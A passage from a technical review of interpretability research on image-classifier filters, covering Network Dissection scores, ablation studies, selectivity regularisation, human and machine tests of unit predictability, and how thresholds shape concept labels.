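On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 34% to 49% of the possible maximum, with no loss of accuracy. The average gate was 0.1000, the lowest possible value, so each of the 64 filters was used for a single class. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points, although Liang and colleagues write that their method does not sacrifice accuracy. The average gate was 0.0016, so with 512 filters and 1,000 classes, each class had less than one fully open gate on average, which may be why accuracy fell.

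The ImageNet scores are also puzzling because they include values above 0.5. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, the mutual information for one class cannot exceed about 0.008, so the published formula cannot produce such scores. Comparing each class with an equally large sample of other images would raise the maximum to 0.69, but the description of the method does not mention this. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the ImageNet scores are weak evidence for the method and are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

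### What activates a filter and what the filter does

The scores so far measure which images or regions activate a filter. The filter's effect on the output also depends on the layers after it. If the next layer gives a perfect lamp detector a weight of zero, the detector has no effect. If three filters detect lamps equally well, the network may lose little when one stops working.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, which he calls coactivation, and removing or changing it must affect what the network can do with the concept, which he calls its functional role. Concept detectors in Network Dissection meet the first condition to some degree, but the IoU provides no evidence on the second.

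Researchers usually test the second condition by ablation. They set a filter's entire feature map to zero for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure how much worse it performs.

### Do selective filters matter more?

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from a fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared each unit's class selectivity with how much removing it increased the network's loss on test images.

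If more selective filters were more important, removing them would do more damage. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 would mean that the units ranked in the same order on both. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others. Repeating the tests with mutual information gave similar results.

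The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 could come from pooling all the layers, even if there were none within any layer, because filters in early layers are less selective and removing them does more damage. Morcos and colleagues checked this by examining each layer separately. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. In the later layers, where researchers usually look for object detectors, selectivity didn't predict importance, but there was no evidence that it was harmful.

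Other experiments led Morcos and colleagues to conclude that highly selective filters may harm a network and that studying them may be misleading. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that generalised best withstood the removal of many filters better than the five that generalised worst. Networks with batch normalisation also withstood removal better than networks without it. The filters in the batch-normalised networks had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class labels, so each filter carried information about more classes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as wheels, so the results may not apply to concept detectors.

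### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one filter hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, removing a filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points.

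These results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall loss Δ is

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_C) / C.

The 23-point drop in accuracy on youth hostels therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365 = 0.06 points. Even a drop from 100% to 0% on one class would lower overall accuracy by just 0.27 points if the other classes stayed the same. Some classes also improve slightly when a filter is removed, which offsets part of the loss.

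For more than half the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing that filter alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a filter with higher class selectivity tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-affected class, but less overall. A filter's IoU with its best concept also predicted the drop for the worst-affected class, but less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that concept detectors spread their contribution over many classes. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, for example, removing a wheel detector mostly harmed classes in which wheels are an important part.

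The largest accuracy loss among hundreds of classes tends to be high because it always picks out the worst case. With 50 test images per class, as in ImageNet, one changed answer shifts a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations, as in the rotation test of Network Dissection, and removed random directions instead of filters. The largest losses were smaller, so picking the worst class does not fully explain the damage from removing filters.

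They also trained a simple classifier on filters from three networks to predict which class would be harmed most by a filter's removal. On filters from two other networks, it was right 38.7% of the time when it used their IoU with each concept and 38.1% when it used their selectivity for each class, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Both scores therefore contain information about what a filter does, although the classifier was wrong for most filters.

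### Removing several filters together

Bau and colleagues (2020) removed groups of filters from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 categories. For each class, they ranked the 512 filters by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images. They then removed the top filters together and tested the network on new images, to avoid choosing and testing filters on the same data.

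For "ski resort", the four most important filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The class accuracy below measures how well the network distinguishes ski resorts from all other scenes. Both groups have equal weight, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Filters removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
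| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 filters nearly destroys the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but barely changes its overall accuracy. Keeping only those 20 largely preserves its ability to recognise ski resorts but nearly destroys its overall accuracy. Across classes, removing the 20 most important filters for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

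A class therefore depends on a small group of filters, but those filters need not be specific to that class, because objects such as trees and houses appear in many kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues found that filters ranked among the four most important for many classes matched their concepts better, as measured by IoU, than filters important to one class or none. So in this network, filters that are less class-selective because they are useful to several classes tend to have higher concept scores.

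Freiesleben is not convinced by the single-filter results. He cites an average loss of about 8% on a class in Zhou and colleagues' experiments and argues that removing all 37 filters that match "airplane" in a ResNet would probably reduce its ability to detect aeroplanes only slightly. The group removals in VGG-16 make this prediction doubtful, because for most classes removing 20 filters was enough to bring accuracy close to chance. But Bau and colleagues chose these filters by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked at their concepts afterwards. A direct test would be to choose filters by their concept, remove them and check whether the network can still detect that concept.

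*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) comes closer to such a test for classes. It selected units in an audio network by their class-specific responses and then switched them off. Removing 26 units shared by "classical" and "jazz" affected classification more than removing random units. It also improved accuracy on "country" and "pop", perhaps because the network had relied on those units too much. The result supports the idea that class-specific units are important, but an audio network provides only indirect evidence about image filters.

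Training can also affect whether a class depends on particular filters. Liang and colleagues removed all filters with a gate above 0.5 for the class "plane" from their gated CIFAR-10 network, which then failed to recognise planes. The standard network still recognised planes after they removed the 10% of its filters that responded most to that class. Apparently, other filters in the standard network could also help recognise planes, while the gates had prevented filters for other classes from learning to do so.

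### Training for more or less selectivity

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether the network had to learn to rely on it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that a network may depend on a selective filter only because of the other filters learned alongside it. Ablation can also make important filters look unimportant if several of them carry the same information and are removed one at a time.

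They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding the index to the loss:

Loss = CE − α · (mean class selectivity).

They average the index over the filters in each layer and then over all layers except the final one, which has to be class-specific. A negative α makes filters less selective, and a positive α makes them more selective. They trained 20 networks at each setting, each with a different random seed, so chance differences between runs are much less of a concern than in the early comparisons of concept detectors.

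| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 2.5 | no change |
| | by a factor of about 20 | falls by about 2 points |
| VGG-16 variant, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | falls by 0.5 points |
| | by a factor of 10 | falls by about 1 point |

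Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet-18, the drop was significant even at the weakest setting, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations, that filters had stopped responding altogether or that they responded to very few images.

A network could lower its selectivity index while remaining selective. It could add a constant to a filter's activations and subtract it in the next layer, or rotate the activations so that mixtures of filters remain selective while single filters do not. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring such changes. The less selective networks still differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so these changes cannot fully explain their lower index.

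They also searched for the mixtures of filters with the highest selectivity. Overall, even these mixtures became less selective as the penalty grew, but in the last two convolutional layers their maximum selectivity hardly changed. The networks may well have kept class information in mixtures of filters in those layers, where single-filter scores do not detect it.

These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need highly class-selective filters. The ablations by Bau and colleagues are compatible with this, because a network trained in the ordinary way may depend on a few filters to recognise ski resorts even if another network can reach the same accuracy by relying on more filters.

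The evidence that more selectivity is harmful is harder to generalise, because Liang and colleagues' gates made filters more class-specific without lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gates act only on the last convolutional layer. Leavitt and Morcos usually changed all layers, but they got similar results when they changed only the last three. The two studies also differ in the training method, the score and the strength of the intervention. Comparing both methods on the same network with the same score could show which of these differences matters.

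### Damaged and adversarial images

In a follow-up study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) also tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 on images with various kinds of damage that could occur naturally. Reducing selectivity raised ResNet-18's average accuracy on damaged images by up to 4 points. Part of this gain could reflect its higher accuracy on undamaged images, so they also computed the ratio between the two accuracies. The ratio improved for 12 of 15 kinds of damage in ResNet-18 and for 15 of 19 in ResNet-20.

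The opposite was true for images altered to fool the network, where the less selective networks made more mistakes than the more selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos found that a small change to the input changed the output more in the less selective networks, which helps an attacker who can choose the most harmful change.

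## Do people find high-scoring filters easier to understand?

A researcher can compute every score described so far without asking anyone whether the filter makes sense. Whether people understand high-scoring filters depends on the task they are given.

### Raters who accept or reject a label

Bau and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers check their labels for filters in the AlexNet trained on Places205. For each filter, a worker saw a phrase and 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, then answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the patches. The phrase was either the label from Network Dissection or the one a person had written in the 2014 hand-labelling study.

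| Convolutional layer | Filters included | Hand-written labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The table covers only filters counted as interpretable, meaning that a first group of raters had accepted their hand-written labels. This selection favours the hand-written labels. A second group of raters then produced the percentages, which don't cover the 62 of 256 filters in the fifth layer that the selection left out. The test found an acceptable automatic label for 71% of the remaining 194 filters, which is 138 filters, or 54% of the whole layer.

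The figure for the first layer is low mostly because of Broden's limited vocabulary. People agreed on a description of each of these 57 filters, but Broden's colour and texture labels could express only a minority of the descriptions. Sometimes the person's label and Network Dissection's label are both reasonable. For one filter in the fourth layer, the person wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection assigned "crosswalk".

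The published percentages are broken down by layer, not by IoU, so they don't show whether raters accept a label with an IoU of 0.30 more often than one with 0.05. The raters also saw only the patches that activated each filter most strongly, so the test could not reveal filters that respond to more than one thing, such as the cat filter that also responds to legs.

### Predicting which image activates a filter

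*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that needs no labels. The participant sees nine images that activate a filter very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the filter's activation range. The participant chooses the one they think activates the filter more strongly. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. Activation here means the average over the feature map, so the score does not depend on where in the image the filter responds.

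Ten participants took the test on filters from GoogLeNet and were right 92% of the time. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthetic, generated by a program to activate the filter as strongly as possible. With only the two photographs and no reference images, they did little better than chance.

A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew about convolutional networks. The number of reference images mattered much more. Accuracy was 91% with nine strong and nine weak natural images, but 73% with a single strong image.

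Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen filters with filters hand-picked for looking interpretable. The hand-picked filters were only slightly easier to predict, and the difference was not significant. This gives some reassurance that the filters in published galleries may not be much easier to understand than typical ones, although the hand-picked filters all came from one type of branch within GoogLeNet's blocks.

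Filters that were easy to predict tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. Those that were hard to predict had very varied reference images or no recognisable concept. Even so, Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had chosen the right image, and the researchers could not explain how they had done it. A person can therefore predict a filter's response without being able to say what it detects.

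### Nine networks and harder pairs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test to compare nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included several versions of ResNet-50, one of them adversarially trained, and two vision transformers. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them instead of sliding filters across the image. Some networks were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

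The researchers randomly selected 84 units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. They count a channel of a convolutional layer as a unit, but the transformers have no such channels. The whole dataset covers 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. Of over 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With natural reference images, all nine networks scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not significant. Larger networks and more training images did not raise the score. ConvNeXt and the transformers scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. Adversarial training made synthetic reference images more useful, but natural ones were still better.

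These are averages, and the scores of single units are much less certain. If a unit's true score is 80%, the standard error from 30 answers is √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 percentage points. Two units whose scores differ by ten points may therefore be equally easy to predict.

A score of 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the two photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger dataset, using photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles and the same reference images as before. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where only one image in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. It fell almost to chance with synthetic reference images. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not reliably easy to predict in the harder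 ones.

The harder test could be unfair if a unit responded very strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because reference images of the first would not help a person predict the second. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one. This makes such units less likely but does not rule them out, because responses to two things, such as heads and legs, could overlap in strength and still form one smooth distribution. Even with such a unit, a person who has seen only the top images does not understand its moderate responses, and the harder test measures that understanding.

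The human scores also help test an idea behind interpretable CNNs, whose filter loss concentrates each feature map around a single peak. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how clear a unit's peak was and how easily people could predict the unit's activity, although they had expected one. Units that were active for only a few images were not easier to predict either. These units came from networks trained without the filter loss, so filters trained with it could behave differently.

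### Right answers by elimination

A participant can also choose the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the participant can choose the other without knowing what the filter detects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) measured this effect by repeating the test on two of the nine networks with images from the middle of the ranking instead of the strongly activating ones. Mid-ranked images carry little information about what activates a unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

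The 2023 scores for these networks were 83% and 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and the transformer about 26, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But subtraction is only one way to correct for the baseline. Suppose participants understand a share k of the trials and otherwise do as well as in the control, with accuracy g. Then

score = k + (1 − k)·g, so k = (score − g)/(1 − g).

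This correction gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 = 0.569 for the transformer, so the two networks score practically the same. The control is good evidence that a three-point difference between networks means little, but it does not show which of the two is easier to understand. It fits the main 2023 result that the networks hardly differ.

### A similarity model in place of observers

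Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the human participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look. DreamSim was fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity, so people are still indirectly involved.

The machine interpretability score imitates a participant who compares each new photograph with the reference images. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two new photographs, and let s(q,E) be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of reference images. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

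p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺,E⁺) − s(q⁺,E⁻)] − [s(q⁻,E⁺) − s(q⁻,E⁻)] } ),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. The only number that the researchers fitted to human data was α, for which they used 5% of the units with human scores.

Here is an invented example:

| Photograph | Similarity to strong images | Similarity to weak images |
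|---|---|---|
| q⁺ | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| q⁻ | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The expression in curly brackets is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. The paper gives α = 0.16, so p = σ(0.064) = 0.52. But the published scores can't have been computed this way. DreamSim uses cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the expression cannot exceed 4 and p cannot exceed 0.65, yet some units score 0.99. Perhaps the code divides by 0.16, which would give p = σ(2.5) = 0.92 in the example, or uses a different scale for similarity.

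The formula also leaves room for elimination. Its terms can be rearranged as

[s(q⁺,E⁺) − s(q⁻,E⁺)] + [s(q⁻,E⁻) − s(q⁺,E⁻)],

and the second bracket involves only the weakly activating images. In the example it contributes 0.15 of the 0.40. If the strong images had nothing in common and the first bracket were zero, p would still be 0.72 (dividing by 0.16).

### How well the machine score matches people

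Across individual units, the machine interpretability score has a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores from 2023. Each human score comes from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect estimate would reach a correlation of about 0.82. Most of the remaining error is therefore noise in the human data.

For whole-network averages, the correlation is 0.98 across 14 test conditions, since two of the nine networks appear at several settings. The nine networks scored almost the same in the easy test, so much of the range probably comes from the harder pairs. The correlation is weaker evidence that the machine score can rank networks of similar quality.

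In a more demanding check, Zimmermann and colleagues predicted human scores before collecting them. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they took the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, excluding units that people had already judged. The average machine score was 0.99 for the high group in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. They then ran the two-image test with 236 new participants. The human scores came close to the predictions, and the correlation across units was 0.85. This result shows that the machine score can predict human scores for units outside the original data, although choosing units from the extremes makes a high correlation easier to get.

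Other automatic measures have gone through similar checks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the two-image test to validate an interpretability index. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes user studies for several measures, including how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they contain several distinct meanings.

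### 835 networks and one training run

The machine score let Zimmermann and colleagues examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet ranked first. The best units scored about the same in every network, so the differences between networks came mainly from the worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5.

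Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have lower machine scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The earlier experiments with people covered only nine networks, too few to show such a relationship with natural images. The correlation describes a tendency across many designs, so making a particular network more accurate need not make its units harder to predict.

Within networks, units in wider layers tended to score higher. This fits the idea that a filter is less likely to become polysemantic if its layer has more filters, and the widened AlexNet also had more detectors. However, the correlation for convolutional layers is based on five groups of layers, and wide layers also tend to be deep.

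Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data and computed the score after each one. The score was above chance even before training, apparently because the untrained units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to recognise. Examples of units whose scores fell sharply fit this hypothesis.

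The concept scores show nearly the reverse. In the ResNet-18 that Khan and colleagues followed, object and scene detectors appeared only after the first pass through the training data, so a count of object detectors would make a network look more interpretable during the same period in which the machine score falls. The two networks had different designs and training images, so computing both scores for one training run would give a better comparison.

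### Ratings beyond the top images

A good label should fit the images that activate a filter and not fit those that don't. Most rating studies, like the one by Bau and colleagues, show people only the images that activate a filter most, which tests only the label's recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation between a filter's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

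Having three people check every image for one label would cost about $600. Checking a small random sample is cheap but nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 90 contains no lizard 91% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore oversampled images likely to affect the result, using SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, to guess which images show the concept. To correct for this, they gave less weight to images that were more likely to be drawn. The method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

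Careless answers are the other problem. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a single worker checking all 50,000 images for lizards would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. To allow for this, the researchers combined the workers' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was. If the prior probability is 1% and two workers both say yes, the odds are

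(0.01/0.99) × (0.87/0.13)² ≈ 0.45,

which corresponds to a probability of only 31%. Combining answers this way, with the prior taken from SigLIP, reduced the number of ratings by another factor of five. Evaluating 1,000 pairs of a filter or neuron and a label cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

The study evaluated labels from five methods for 100 filters from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 neurons from a vision transformer. On the ResNet-50, Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per filter, had the highest average correlation, 0.178, compared with 0.150 for CLIP-Dissect. These figures use the same prior for every image. A prior from SigLIP gives higher figures but makes the comparison less fair, because Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels.

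These correlations are all low. A correlation of 0.178 means that the concept's presence accounts for about 3% of the variation in a filter's activation. Rating errors probably lower the figure somewhat. Still, a label that seems to fit a filter's top images may be a poor predictor of how the filter responds to most others. The sharp drop in accuracy on harder pairs in the two-image test is consistent with this.

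Network Dissection was not among the five methods. In an automatic screening that used SigLIP instead of raters, its labels for the ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.124, compared with 0.241 for Linear Explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low correlation to Broden, which lacks the animal species that late filters in ImageNet networks often detect. They think Network Dissection might do better on early layers or on networks trained on scenes.

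### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. They tested features of six vision transformers but no filters of convolutional networks. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features. Only a few of these are active at a time, and each is meant to have a single meaning.

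Participants first saw images that activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it was active. For localizability, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. The score is 50 if the heatmap value at that point is average and 100 if it is the highest in the image. For semanticity, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers then used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the image regions that activated the feature, which they call plausibility, and another model to measure how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

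| Network | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

The results come from 377 participants and about 13,400 responses. All four networks trained without class labels scored below ViT-B, which is similar in size. The measures ranked the networks in largely the same order, but people's confidence did not follow that order. People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which had the lowest localizability and agreement. Asking people whether a feature seems clear therefore can't replace testing whether they understand it.

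Colin and colleagues report that interpretability is unrelated to accuracy, but the evidence is weak because they used only six networks. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant in so small a sample but is about the same as the correlation Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 networks.

People found it easier to locate and describe features whose activity was concentrated in a small area. Averaged over each network, concentration and localizability had a correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no such benefit for single units in the two-image test. The different tasks may explain part of this discrepancy, since a concentrated response gives people an obvious place to click, but they cannot explain all of it because the descriptions also improved. The pointing test would suit interpretable CNNs because it directly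 measures whether people can tell which part a filter follows.

It is also unclear how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. In an exploratory analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues used the machine interpretability score to compare a network's original units with features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference.

### Predictability and IoU

These tests provide only indirect evidence about IoU, but they suggest that a filter's IoU can be a poor guide to how well people predict it. In Bau and colleagues' check, the automatic labels were much worse in early layers than in late ones. In the two-image test on GoogLeNet, people predicted filters well in most layers. So an early filter can be easy to predict even if Broden has no good name for it.

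The rankings of networks differ too. GoogLeNet came fourth of five architectures by unique detectors, but first of 835 networks by the machine interpretability score. This may be partly because the ranking by unique detectors counts concepts in the last convolutional layer, while the machine score is an average over units from nearly all layers.

Colin and colleagues argue that Network Dissection conflates matching a concept with being interpretable. Their experiments don't test this directly, since they compare networks by how closely each network's measure of similarity matches people's judgments of similarity, and they don't compute IoU.

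The human data from 2023 would allow a direct test. Zimmermann and colleagues published the responses for all 767 units, so a researcher could compute the IoU of the convolutional units on Broden and correlate it with the human scores without recruiting new participants. Because those scores are noisy, a correlation of about 0.8 would be close to the maximum.

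## How far do the thresholds and the labelled images decide the score?

A filter's IoU and label depend partly on settings the researcher chooses: how strong an activation must be to count, how high the IoU must be for a match, and which labelled images to use. Changing any of these can give the same filter a different label, or none.

### The activation threshold

Network Dissection counts a filter as active where its activation is in the top 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues tried other shares, from 0.25% to 4%, on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Below 0.5%, they found fewer object detectors, because the small active regions missed some objects. With larger shares, more filters matched colours, textures and large regions. For example, one filter matched paintings and another horses at 0.5%, but the best label for both was the colour brown at a larger share.

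Zhou and colleagues chose a tight threshold to find the specific concepts that activate a filter most. This is a reasonable aim, but the number of object detectors found in a layer then depends partly on the threshold.

### A ceiling for large and small concepts

Part of the shift from objects to colours follows from arithmetic. Let m be the share of the counted pixels where the filter is active, and c the share that carries the concept's label. The two regions cannot share more than the smaller of these areas, and together they cover at least the larger one, so

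IoU ≤ min(m, c) / max(m, c).

If the filter is active on 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, even if the entire active region lies on the concept. The table gives this maximum for other concepts. The last column shows how much of the active region must lie on the concept for the filter to reach an IoU of 0.04, the cut-off for a concept detector.

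| Pixels with the label | Ceiling with 0.5% active | Ceiling with 4% active | Overlap needed for 0.04 with 0.5% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.003 | impossible |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.025 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.125 | 7.7% |
| 4% | 0.125 | 1 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.20 | impossible |

If a filter is active on 0.5% of the pixels, it cannot count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of them. If it is active on 4%, the upper limit disappears, but the lower one rises to 0.16%. A looser threshold therefore makes colours easier to match and rules out many small objects, whatever the filters have learned.

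Colours are close to the upper limit on coverage. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels, and a filter can score at most 0.055 for a colour that common. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a filter that responds only to that colour will still not count as its detector.

These figures assume that the filter is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count towards the score. Network Dissection sets the threshold on all of Broden, but computes the IoU only on images with a label from the concept's category. This makes little difference for colours, because nearly every image has colour labels, but it can matter a great deal for textures. The 47 textures have about 140 images each, together roughly a tenth of Broden. If a filter is active only in those images, its active region covers about 5% of their pixels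 instead of 0.5%, which changes the ceiling. Enlarging the feature map to the size of the image also changes the active area somewhat.

### Labels for weaker activations

With Clustered Compositional Explanations, La Rosa and colleagues label weaker activations as well as the strongest ones. They divide a filter's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, which groups similar values, and label each range with a formula of three concepts.

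They also applied the method to untrained networks, whose filters have not learned any concepts. Every range received a label made up of colours or of colours and very general concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". La Rosa and colleagues call these default labels, because the search arrives at them when activations are random. They call a range with such a label unspecialised. These are their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes:

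| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 93% |
| Second | 0.15 | 37% |
| Third | 0.12 | 1% |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0% |
| Highest | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest IoU, although its labels are usually the same as those of an untrained network. On average, 54% of its active area lay on the label, and it covered 34% of the label's area. A region scattered at random over 34% of all pixels would produce the same two figures for a label that covered 54% of them, with an IoU of

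1 / (1/0.54 + 1/0.34 − 1) = 0.26.

An IoU of 0.27 may be no better than chance when both regions are large, but an IoU of 0.04 can be many times higher than chance when only 0.5% of the pixels are active. Comparing IoUs from different activation ranges therefore requires knowing the size of the regions.

The unspecialised activations are the ones close to zero. In a layer of DenseNet-161 without a ReLU, activations can be negative, so the values near zero fall in the middle range, which is the third. In that layer, 95% of the third ranges were unspecialised, compared with only 5% of the lowest and highest ranges. Strongly negative activations can therefore also match specific concepts, and a threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations misses them.

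Weaker activations also affect the network's output. When La Rosa and colleagues removed the activations in one range, 9.7% to 13.8% of predictions changed, depending on the range. Removing just the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, so a strong activation probably matters more than a weak one on average.

Examining all five activation ranges greatly increases the number of filters judged polysemantic. Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of filters combined unrelated concepts in their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 filters across all five ranges and found unrelated concepts in about 85%. One filter matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation strengths. La Rosa and colleagues warn that this judgement is subjective. The 85% figure also depends on how one treats the default labels, which describe the lowest range of nearly every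 filter.

La Rosa and colleagues saw the same shift from objects to colours when they loosened the threshold, but doubt that larger active regions explain it. Their first argument is that colours and objects have similar average areas, yet loosening the threshold affects them in opposite ways. This is unconvincing if those areas come only from images that contain the label. The average colour appears in about 120 times as many Broden images as the average object, so it would still cover about 120 times as many pixels overall. Their second argument is better. They compared ranges of equal width from the top and bottom of the activations and found different kinds of labels. Size alone cannot explain that difference, so filters probably respond to different concepts at different strengths.

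### Is 0.04 too low?

Zhou and colleagues give no counts to support their claim that changing the 0.04 cut-off does not change the ranking of the networks, so readers cannot check how far it holds. Freiesleben objects that the cut-off is surprisingly low and unexplained. He adds that even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30, that few filters in the ResNet exceed 0.04, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any filter.

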